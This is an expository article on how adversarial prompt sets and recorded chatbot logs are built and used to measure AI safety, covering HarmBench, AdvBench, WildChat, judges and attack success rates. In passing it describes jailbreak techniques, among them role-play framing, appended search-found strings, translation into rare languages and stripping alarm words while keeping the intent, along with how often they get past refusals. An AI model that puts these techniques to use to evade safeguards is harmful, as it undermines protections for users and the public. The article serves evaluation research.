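# Adversarial prompt sets and records of real human activity as data for evaluating AI

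## Recorded behaviour and prompts written to cause failure

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text someone gives the model is the prompt, and the text the model generates in reply is the response. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are language models that people use through a chat window. Their developers usually add their own instructions to what the user types.

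Developers also train these models to decline certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. A response that declines a request is called a refusal. To measure how reliably a model refuses, or how often it misbehaves in other ways, an evaluator sends it prompts and examines the responses. The choice of prompts largely determines what the results can mean. The evaluator can use recorded data, which people produced for their own purposes and someone collected afterwards. Chat logs are the obvious choice for a chatbot, though researchers studying other systems have long used social media posts and photographs. The evaluator can also use an adversarial prompt set, a collection of inputs that someone wrote or selected expecting them to make a model behave badly.

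Adversarial prompt sets are part of red teaming, the practice of trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace red teaming to military war games, where one team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. They say the practice then moved to computer security, as simulated break-ins, and later to large language models (LLMs). Several of the researchers they interviewed dated the move to LLMs to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

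### How a recorded dataset comes about

Platforms log what people do, and researchers then sample, filter and label the logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues made *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of chatbot conversations, in this way. They offered internet users free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their transcripts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that users had to agree twice after learning that researchers would publish the conversations. The service stored the text of each exchange with its time and the technical details that a browser sends. *WildFeedback* (2024) describes how, before release, the team ran software to protect personal information, looked up the country and state behind each internet address and replaced the address with a scrambled code.

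The first release of WildChat holds a little over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Few studies use all of them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the 478,498 conversations in English. It excluded those in which the model refused at once, which left nothing to analyse, and those that WildChat's own tags mark as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The tagged conversations were mostly requests for explicit material, inputs too ambiguous to sort, and jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals). The study then drew 100,000 of the remaining conversations at random for labelling. None of them were written for the study, but its selection still shaped the data heavily and removed the conversations that someone studying misuse would want to keep.

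Another log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds about a million conversations with 25 models, from up to 210,000 internet addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Companies also have their own deployment traffic, the conversations and tasks that a released model receives from its users, but outsiders may never see it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be published, so it repeated its analyses on a newer WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations. For WildChat, it had to treat each scrambled internet address as one user, which is far less reliable than Microsoft's combination of account logins and cookies. It also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that was not really conversation.

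### How an adversarial prompt set comes about

People who write adversarial prompts usually start from a list of harms. To build *HarmBench*, one of the best-known sets, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into a single summary. Guided by this summary, several of them wrote requests by hand that they judged would break laws or widely held norms. They then repeatedly reviewed the requests and removed or altered any that many people might have good reason to make. Their example of a request to avoid is a question about inserting custom DNA into a virus, since students and researchers who ask it probably far outnumber would-be attackers. The finished set has 510 "behaviours" in seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright violation.

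A behaviour in this sense only describes what the model should not do, e.g. write a program that secretly records keystrokes. An attack method turns this description into one or more test cases. The simplest method is to make the request directly. Others wrap the request in role-play or a fictional scene, rephrase it until the model complies, or append a string of characters, found by automated search, that weakens refusals.

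AdvBench, from the year before, was made faster. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it to test the attack they introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They wrote 50 harmful instructions and 100 harmful statements themselves, then repeatedly showed an "uncensored" model five examples and had it generate ten more. Their paper reports 500 instructions and 500 statements, but the instructions file in circulation has 520, the number given in *ALTSTEER* (2026). Machine generation led to repetitive and unusable entries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) counts several dozen that essentially ask how to build a bomb, and cites one that no text model could carry out, a request to produce a music video.

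A prompt in such a set usually does not make a model fail by itself. When Zou and colleagues sent 388 AdvBench-style instructions to five commercial models of the time without any attack, one model complied with 8% of them, another with 1.8%, and the other three with none. They had chosen the requests for their content and relied on the attack to make the models comply.

Some makers also try candidate prompts on real systems and keep only some of them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by MLCommons, an organisation that produces shared tests for AI systems. They ran candidate prompts on several systems, and people then checked which ones would survive rewriting as jailbreaks. The team chose 24 prompts for each of eleven kinds of hazard, 264 in all, and sent them to eight models both in plain form and after applying jailbreak techniques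 taken from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. On average, the models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of the transformed ones. Three of the larger models did better on the transformed prompts than on the plain ones, and the team is unsure why. Those models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, or they may have learnt to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever its content.

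### Judges and the attack success rate

The judge that decides which responses count as failures may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort responses into types) or a second language model working from written instructions. HarmBench's main judge is a modified version of Meta's Llama 2 that answers yes or no to whether a response shows the behaviour. Its rules, reprinted in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), exclude vague or very short instances and responses that only discuss the behaviour, but count a harmful response with a warning attached and a program that would not run. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had tried to do the task, separately from how well it did it.

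From these verdicts comes the attack success rate. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a model *f*, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the *N* test cases that the attack method produces, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response to one of them, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. This is a share of attempts. Many papers report a share of goals under the same name. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe the common version in which a goal counts as achieved once any one of several responses passes the judge. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries scores about 60% when the attacker gets 90 of them.

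The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the counting rule. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three fairly small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. More careful judges also disagree with each other. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used ones, starting from the observation that each has its own built-in definition of success.

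### Where the makers get their prompts

According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, most earlier research on how people work with data concerned material from real-world settings, such as social media content and image recognition. They say that makers of red-teaming datasets design prompts to provoke failures and explore a model's limits, rather than capturing "naturally occurring human activity". This makes the work open-ended and leaves much of the decision about what to include to the maker's judgement.

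To see how people make that judgement, the researchers interviewed 22 people who make or use such datasets. They searched two public platforms, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, for red-teaming datasets and projects, and listed 107 qualified candidates. They ranked these by downloads, citations and similar signs of influence, and invited 76, starting from the top. Twelve of those who accepted had created a dataset and ten had reused one. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the two interviewers coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

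The sample came mostly from universities. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students, all had a background in computer science, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to talk. The sample therefore provides good evidence about the public datasets that academics build and borrow, but its evidence on what happens inside AI companies is limited.

Many interviewees reuse existing datasets, either because little else was available when they began or because using the same prompts as earlier papers makes results comparable. They also adopt the earlier makers' idea of harm, though one interviewee deleted 100 copyright requests from HarmBench because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation. Other interviewees create new datasets. One started by asking what the application was for, since an insurance company's assistant needs different tests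 from a general chatbot. He then combined human-written prompts, which he found subtler, with machine-generated ones, which covered more topics.

The remaining approach is to derive data from human interactions with models, which four interviewees had done. One organised competitions in which contestants tried to jailbreak models under set constraints. Another ran sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque. A third used conversations between real users and a chatbot, and a fourth collected forum posts in which anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot.

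The best count of how often each method is used comes from *SafetyPrompts*, a review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) of 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. They found the datasets through their own list, suggestions from other researchers and the references in each paper. The review covers more than adversarial prompt sets, since 33 of the datasets test for social bias and many others use plain questions. People wrote 70 of the 144 datasets by hand, and in most cases they also wrote the accompanying paper. Another 26 consist of templates that a program fills in. One of these combines 26 sentence patterns with some 600 descriptions of people to produce about 460,000 test cases. Language models generated the whole of 21 of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024. Very few datasets contain natural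 conversations between users and models.

Reuse grew quickly over the same period. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets took material from older ones; in 2024, 34 of 59 did. The supply has kept growing, and Solanke's *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks, but researchers still return to the familiar sources. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of refusals across languages, uses 300 requests sampled from HarmBench and AdvBench. *Chain of Risk* (2026) combines prompts from HarmBench and five similar collections with unsafe queries that real users typed into WildChat, all in one column with a label for the source.

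### Why someone wrote a text, and why someone kept it

That mixed pool does not fit neatly into the contrast between captured human activity and prompts designed to provoke failure. Neither does the work of two of the four interviewees who drew on human interactions, because forum posts and users' conversations are captured human activity. Separating why someone wrote a text from how it entered the collection resolves the difficulty.

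| Material | Why the writer wrote it | How it entered the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question in a chat log | To get an answer | The service logged everything |
| Real user's jailbreak attempt in a chat log | To get something the model refuses | The service logged everything |
| Web text chosen for toxicity | To address other people | Researchers looked for toxic language |
| Entry in a red-teaming competition | To beat the model | Organisers kept every attempt, or only the successes |
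| Production conversation on which a model failed | Usually, to get help with something | The model's failure |
| AdvBench or HarmBench request | To test models or attacks | The makers judged it harmful |

A jailbreak attempt in WildChat is adversarial, but it is also a record of real behaviour. The user wanted something from the model, such as an explicit story, and was not trying to test it. Because the service stored whatever users sent, the share of jailbreak attempts in the log reflects how often its users made them. A researcher who extracts only the tagged jailbreaks keeps the texts but loses the information about how common they were.

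RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 set that model developers have used widely, contains 100,000 prompts taken from web pages, with toxicity scores from an automatic classifier. The people who wrote those sentences were addressing other people and probably had no language model in mind, so the set is adversarial only because of how the prompts were selected. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list it as an early red-teaming dataset. This fits their definition, which is based on what a dataset is used for, but is in tension with their remark about naturally occurring activity.

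Competition prompts look like the purest adversarial case, since every contestant is trying to break the model. But a competition is also a platform with a log. The organiser among the interviewees had more than two million interactions from a single event, far too many to check by hand. Published whole, such a log is a full record of what those contestants tried under those rules, failed attempts included. If the organisers publish only the winning entries, they add a selection by success, and a reader can no longer tell how hard the model was to break. (The same organiser did not think that any collection of attacks could be called representative.)

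Conversations kept because a model failed on them are the easiest to misread, because each one is genuine. The interviewee who worked with users' conversations ran an automatic filter to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose replies a second classifier labelled harmful. OpenAI builds test sets from difficult conversations in its production traffic. Such material meets both definitions, because people produced it for their own purposes and someone then selected it expecting models to fail on it. A model that failed on these conversations once will probably fail on many of them again, however rare they are among everything its users send.

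## How the two kinds of text differ when measured

A chat log and an adversarial prompt set can differ because their writers wanted different things, because different people wrote them, or because the collectors kept different material. Comparing finished collections cannot separate these causes, but an experiment can if similar people write for the same task and only some of them try to fool a model. Researchers ran such experiments before ChatGPT existed, using small classifiers and question-answering programs instead of chatbots.

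### Writing with and without a model to beat

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to label messages offensive or safe. They then asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a new acquaintance. The standard version of the task had no other requirement. In the adversarial version, the classifier also had to label the message safe, and workers saw its label and had two tries to earn each point. Each version produced 3,000 messages. The researchers collected the adversarial messages in three rounds and, after each round, retrained the classifier on the attacks collected so far.

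Annotators examined 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round without knowing which were which. They found profanity in 13% of the standard messages and in none of the adversarial ones. Negation appeared in 12% of the standard messages and 23% of the adversarial ones, and figurative language in 11% and 19%. Knowledge of the world, for example that many cultures find eating cats offensive, played a part in 8% of the standard messages and 14% of the adversarial ones. Across the full sets, the word "not" appeared in 2.8% of standard messages, 5.8% of those from the first adversarial round and 9.8% of those from the third.

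Part of this difference may come from the classifier rather than the writers. Dinan and colleagues kept only the adversarial messages that the classifier had passed, and in the first round it caught 25.7% of those submitted. A word list finds profanity in 18.2% of the standard messages, so a classifier that reliably caught swearing could have removed nearly all of it even if nobody had changed how they wrote. Filtering explains the extra negation less well. If the adversarial workers had used "not" as often as the standard ones, and every rejected message had lacked the word, about 3.8% of the remaining messages would have contained it, which is below the 5.8% in the data. The workers therefore probably wrote differently. But the paper describes no random assignment, so the people who took the two tasks may have differed from the start.

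Random assignment deals with that problem. If chance alone decides who gets which task, the groups will on average contain the same mix of careful and careless writers. A difference between their texts that is too large to be luck must then come from the task. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of this kind with 741 writers. Everyone read short passages from Wikipedia and wrote five questions about each, marking the answer in the text. The study randomly assigned each writer to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write with no model present. BERT and ELECTRA were language models of the time, which the researchers had trained to answer such questions. All groups had the same pool of passages and the same base pay. Writers with a model to fool also saw its answers and earned 15 cents extra for each question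 it got wrong, so the study measures the combined effect of trying to fool a model, seeing its answers and being offered a bonus.

The researchers also separated the effect of how the questions were written from the effect of selecting those that fooled BERT. For each passage on which someone had fooled BERT, they took the successful questions, then drew the same number at random from all the questions the adversarial group had written about that passage, successful or not, and the same number again from the group without a model. The table counts first words in the 1,130 questions they set aside from each collection for checking models.

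| First word | No model present | Written to fool BERT, random draw | Written to fool BERT, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Giving people a model to fool reduced the number of "when" questions from 148 to 103, and keeping only the questions that fooled it reduced the number to 50. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that workers noticed BERT was good at dates and names and switched to other questions. In samples of 100, questions that needed numerical reasoning were more common when workers tried to fool BERT (18 in the random draw, compared with 7 with no model) but not when they tried to fool ELECTRA (9 compared with 10). So the texts depended on which model workers were trying to fool, as well as on whether they were trying to fool one.

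The researchers trained three models on each kind of question to see whether the difference affected their performance. Those trained on adversarial questions usually did better on adversarial tests from earlier research. On one such test, the model RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On nine of 12 other existing question-answering datasets, however, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten percentage points on six of them. On biomedical questions it scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training. The two kinds of question require partly different skills, at least for models of that size.

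A longer experiment suggests that adversarial writing is not narrow by nature. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of collection on ten paragraphs. In each round, workers wrote statements that did or did not follow from a paragraph. One group worked without a model, another wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test consisted of almost 1,000 statements that researchers wrote without a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the most accurate models. By the end, models trained on statements written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data, and the statements were more varied in vocabulary and grammar. A trick that worked in one round was likely to fail in the next, which pushed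 workers to look for others. The 26% figure may not carry over to other material, since the experiment used only ten paragraphs. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports a similar but smaller benefit. Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests and in new subject areas, but slightly worsened them on standard tests.

Language models now write many attacks, and the instructions they receive also affect how often those attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model. They then sent 22,500 attacks to five target models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate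 was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. However, the examples and definitions came from the original five texts, so something else in those texts could explain these differences. The researchers did vary the level of detail deliberately. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the broad category, and 5.3% when they named a specific harm such as making the poison ricin. Two adversarial sets about the same danger may therefore differ because their writers received different instructions.

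### Recorded text from another setting

Recorded data also has a transfer problem. In 2023, most datasets for detecting toxic language came from social media or model-generated text. In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well detectors built on such data handled conversations with a chatbot. They randomly sampled the first messages that people had sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks that spring. Four researchers labelled the sample, skipping messages that an automatic tool scored as very unlikely to be toxic. A trial suggested that this shortcut missed one toxic message in 48. The finished set has 10,166 messages, 7.10% of them toxic.

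Existing detectors did badly. Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, caught 2.7% of the toxic messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7%. HateBERT, a research model, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic. The researchers then trained a small model separately on each of six older datasets and tested it on the chatbot messages. They report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector catches most of the toxic messages and raises few false alarms. Training on Jigsaw, a large set of online comments, gave 28.4, and training on RealToxicityPrompts, the set of web sentences selected for toxicity, gave 47.7. The best older dataset was ConvAbuse, a set of abusive messages that people sent to earlier conversational systems, at 51.6. Training on half of the ToxicChat messages gave 72.1.

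That ordering suggests that the setting matters more than whether the text is genuine. People on social media mostly state their views, while people using a chatbot ask questions and give instructions. A harmful request to a chatbot can look like a polite instruction. A detector that has learnt the style of social media posts therefore has few cues to use in chatbot messages, although real people wrote both for their own reasons.

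Chat logs also differ from each other. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over several collections, and it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, where people uploaded conversations they wanted to show others. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of the WildChat messages. The two agreed on only 3.73%, a little over a third of the messages that either one flagged. Given how little OpenAI's tool caught in ToxicChat, these figures are better for comparing logs than for estimating how much harmful material they contain.

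Adversarial sets vary just as much. The requests in HarmBench average about 18 tokens, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). The disguised requests in WildJailbreak average about 142, because its makers had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using jailbreak tactics taken from real users. Success with one style does not reliably predict success with another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one safety filter classified 91.0% of 1,300 public benchmark prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study, which placed their requests in a more innocent-looking context. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. The new prompts may have been harder, but the difference between the two drops suggests that the first filter relied heavily on features of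 the public prompts.

### Distances between whole collections

Newer comparisons skip the experiment and measure the finished collections directly. They usually rely on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of a few hundred numbers, called a vector, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

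cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a result near 0 means the texts have little in common. An older method, TF-IDF, builds the vectors by counting words and giving more weight to those that few texts contain.

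*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) used word counts and embeddings to compare prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by word counts and 0.19 by embeddings. Their average similarity to the user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 by word counts and 0.055 by embeddings.

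The similarity scores show that the benchmarks concentrate on certain topics and phrasings, and so differ from general chatbot use. They cannot show that the prompts are artificial, because any collection with a theme would differ in the same way. The cooking questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, would resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the log, even though all of them are genuine.

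Kaur also concludes that the two benchmarks sample "a narrow, partially redundant region of adversarial prompt space". The study's distances fit this poorly. Besides averaging over pairs of prompts, Kaur used two measures that compare whole collections by both location and spread. On these measures, the benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the user queries. If AdvBench and HarmBench shared one narrow region, they should be much closer to each other than to ordinary chat. The distances suggest two compact clusters in different places, each some distance from ordinary use. This reading is uncertain, because the measures can also place a compact collection far from a scattered one with the same centre. An average similarity between AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, in the same units as the other averages, would help settle the question.

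Kaur stresses that the comparison covers only ordinary use, whichever reading is right. LMSYS-Chat-1M may not be a pure sample of ordinary use, since some visitors to a service with 25 models were probably trying them out. An adversarial set could differ greatly from everyday questions and still resemble what real attackers send, as its makers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

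### Alarm words and near-copies

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compare adversarial prompts with those of real attackers. Both work at Labelbox, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. They counted the most frequent words, pairs and triples of words in AdvBench and the 200 standard requests of HarmBench, after removing common words and verbs of instruction such as "write" and "create". Many were openly criminal or alarming, including the words "steal" and "hack" and the triples "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft". Models that had refused most of these requests complied with most of them once the researchers removed the overt wording and kept the intent.

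The counts reflect AdvBench more than HarmBench because AdvBench supplies 520 of the 720 requests. Many of AdvBench's requests are also very similar to each other. Golchin and Wetter computed the cosine similarity between every two requests in a set and called a request duplicated if its similarity to at least one other reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench is duplicated. At 0.85, only about 11% of its requests are unique, against nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench is far less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at the same threshold, against 3.5% for its own GSM8K sample.

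These figures are compatible with Kaur's average similarity of 0.19, even though both studies used the same embedding model. An AdvBench request counts as a duplicate if it closely matches just one of the other 519, however little it resembles the rest. The set can therefore have a low average similarity and still contain many small groups of near-copies on unrelated subjects. Such groups are to be expected, since a model generated most of the set from a few examples at a time. Near-copies also mean that the set contains fewer separate tests than requests.

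The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates the contrast. Golchin and Wetter consider it lenient, since nobody expects maths problems to be unusual or cleverly built. But a GSM8K problem is a short story with its own people, objects and quantities, while an AdvBench request is typically a single sentence, and many begin the same way. Short sentences that open the same way will score as similar even when they ask for different things. A set of short harmless instructions would have been a fairer baseline. AdvBench would still look repetitive against it, since over 11% of its requests have an almost exact copy at a similarity threshold of 0.99.

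### Whether real attackers avoid such wording

Golchin and Wetter draw the broader conclusion that these datasets misrepresent real attacks. This depends on their claim that even minimally capable attackers rarely use such overt language, because it sets off safety mechanisms. They cite older work on computer security and deception, research on evading automatic classifiers, and a 2022 red-teaming study to support the claim, but they do not examine a sample of real attacks on chatbots.

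The available logs give little support to the premise as a claim about everyone who sends harmful requests. In ToxicChat, 7.10% of messages were toxic, but only 1.75% were jailbreaks, which Lin and colleagues defined as deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot with seemingly harmless text. About three-quarters of the toxic messages therefore involved no such trick. But "toxic" here means offensive or otherwise undesirable content, and someone who types abuse or asks for an explicit story may behave differently from someone planning a fraud.

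A much larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), seems to point the same way. The researchers pooled 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including two from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. In a sample of about 104,000, they compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on measures such as length, range of vocabulary and how far a program could compress the text. They express each difference as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. It ranges from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no difference. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016, and only three passed the researchers' threshold of 0.15 for a small effect. In their view, real jailbreaks are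 about as complex as ordinary conversation.

Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak makes this weak evidence about disguise. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automatic classifiers scored both the user's and the model's text as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text was scored as toxic. A request in calm, innocent language would normally have gone into the "normal" group, even if it drew out something dangerous. Selecting attacks by their toxic wording produces a set of attacks that contain alarming words, even if many other attacks don't.

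The experiment by Dinan and colleagues is better evidence on this point, although it concerned insults. Their workers probably changed how they wrote when they had to get past a classifier. Attackers who keep trying after a refusal may well do the same, while someone who asks once and gives up has no reason to. The premise is plausible for persistent attackers but doubtful for the rest, and nobody has yet measured what share of real attacks comes from each group.

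AdvBench and HarmBench leave the work of getting past the model to a separate attack method, so their prompts were written under conditions closer to those of Dinan's standard group. Blunt wording is a reasonable way to state a goal, but it becomes misleading when an evaluator sends the bare requests to a model and treats the refusals as evidence of how the model would handle a determined attacker.

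## What a failure rate is a rate of

If a model refuses 95% of the requests in a test set, the 95% describes that set. Readers usually want to know about a larger set, such as all the requests the model will receive next year. In statistics, the target population is the full set of cases a conclusion is about, and the estimand is the exact quantity a measurement should estimate. The observed percentage can be a good estimate of one quantity and a poor estimate of another.

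Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this vocabulary to attack success rates. They describe an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years. Concluding that the new treatment is better assumes that the result holds for patients outside the trial and that three-year survival is the right thing to compare. Comparisons of attack success rates rest on similar assumptions. They say the threat model has to specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their access to the model. The reported rate has no definite estimand until these are specified. They find that many studies go straight from a vague idea of safety to a set of prompts and a table of rates.

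Even for one model and one behaviour, the result can depend on the target population. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives early figures from live traffic for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5's replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

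### Failure rates and shares of traffic

For a released model, the estimand is often the share of all conversations in which it fails. To see what goes into that share, divide the traffic into kinds of input that do not overlap. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the traffic, and the model fails on a fraction *f*ₖ of it, the deployment failure rate is

*F* = Σ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ

where the shares add up to 1. An adversarial prompt set estimates one *f*, the failure rate on hostile requests. It contains no information about the matching *w*, because its makers decided how many prompts to write. A random sample of traffic estimates the whole sum, but it may contain too few hostile requests to measure their failure rate.

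Suppose that hostile requests make up 0.1% of traffic, and that two models fail at these rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on hostile requests | 5% | 1% |
| Failure rate on ordinary requests | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Hostile failures per million conversations | 50 | 10 |
| Ordinary failures per million conversations | about 100 | about 300 |
| All failures per million conversations | about 150 | about 310 |

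B fails a fifth as often as A on the adversarial set but about twice as often in use. Of a million requests, B has 40 fewer failures than A on the 1,000 hostile ones but about 200 more on the other 999,000. An evaluator who tried 1,000 ordinary conversations on each model would probably see no failures and might conclude that ordinary use did not matter.

The ranking depends on the share of requests that are hostile, and B has fewer total failures once that share exceeds about 0.5%. A share that high is plausible, since jailbreak attempts were more than three times as common as that in ToxicChat.

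The choice of which model to release also depends on how much harm each failure does, so neither the adversarial score nor the total count is enough to decide it. If a hostile failure is *h* times as harmful as an ordinary one, A's total harm per million conversations is about 50*h* + 100 and B's is about 10*h* + 300. The two are equal when *h* is about 5, so anyone who thinks hostile failures are worse than that should prefer B.

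People can reasonably choose very different values of *h* for different harms. The commentary *GPT-5.6 The System Card* welcomes OpenAI's growing attention to production traffic, arguing that it matters little if a model can be coaxed into hateful statements when it rarely makes them in practice. That reasoning works for insults, but it would be a poor guide to requests for help with a biological weapon, where one success could do more harm than any number of rude replies.

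The failure rate on hostile requests is an average over different hazards, such as fraud and harassment. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, weights every hazard equally, regardless of how often attackers pursue it. A set with more requests about fraud and fewer about harassment could produce a different rate for the same model.

Developers often report some of these rates separately, without the shares. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Reporting both rates is useful because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests. But the two rates cannot be combined in the formula, because a needless refusal is a different kind of failure from a harmful response. A reader would still need to know how often ordinary requests lead to harmful responses.

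### One try or the best of many

The 5% and 1% in the example are rates per conversation, whereas many published attack success rates are the share of goals achieved in at least one of several tries. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this difference can matter with a published comparison of two attack methods on a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, in which the newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%.

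The judge saw one response per request for the older method, while for the newer one the experimenters generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 configurations of the model. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge judged only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using this program instead of the judge to pick the response lowered the success rate only modestly, so the 89% is close to the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds. For a request with a 1% chance per try, the earlier formula for independent attempts gives 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The newer method may still be better, but comparing 89% with 31% doesn't show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

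The average success rate per try does not determine the best-of-many rate either. If the average is 20% because a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate after 49 tries is still 20%. If it is 20% because every request has a 20% chance, 49 tries succeed on practically all of them. The researchers observed a milder version of this in their experiment with 100 harmful requests. Success on a single try stayed near 20% under most configurations, but the best-of-49 rate rose considerably under some of them. Those configurations raised many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one and lowered the chance for others.

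They also sent 160 requests from another study, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model. That study had reported success on 31% of the requests with a single try. When they sent each request 50 times, under a setting that made the model's output more varied, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the other study's 17 attack methods had scored 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an attack that needs 50 tries should at least beat 50 plain repetitions.

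Scoring an attack by the best of many tries is appropriate for a determined attacker who can retry easily and needs only one success, but it greatly overstates how often a single hostile message gets through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the model's success against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed, instead of fixing one number. The model succeeds at *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n*.

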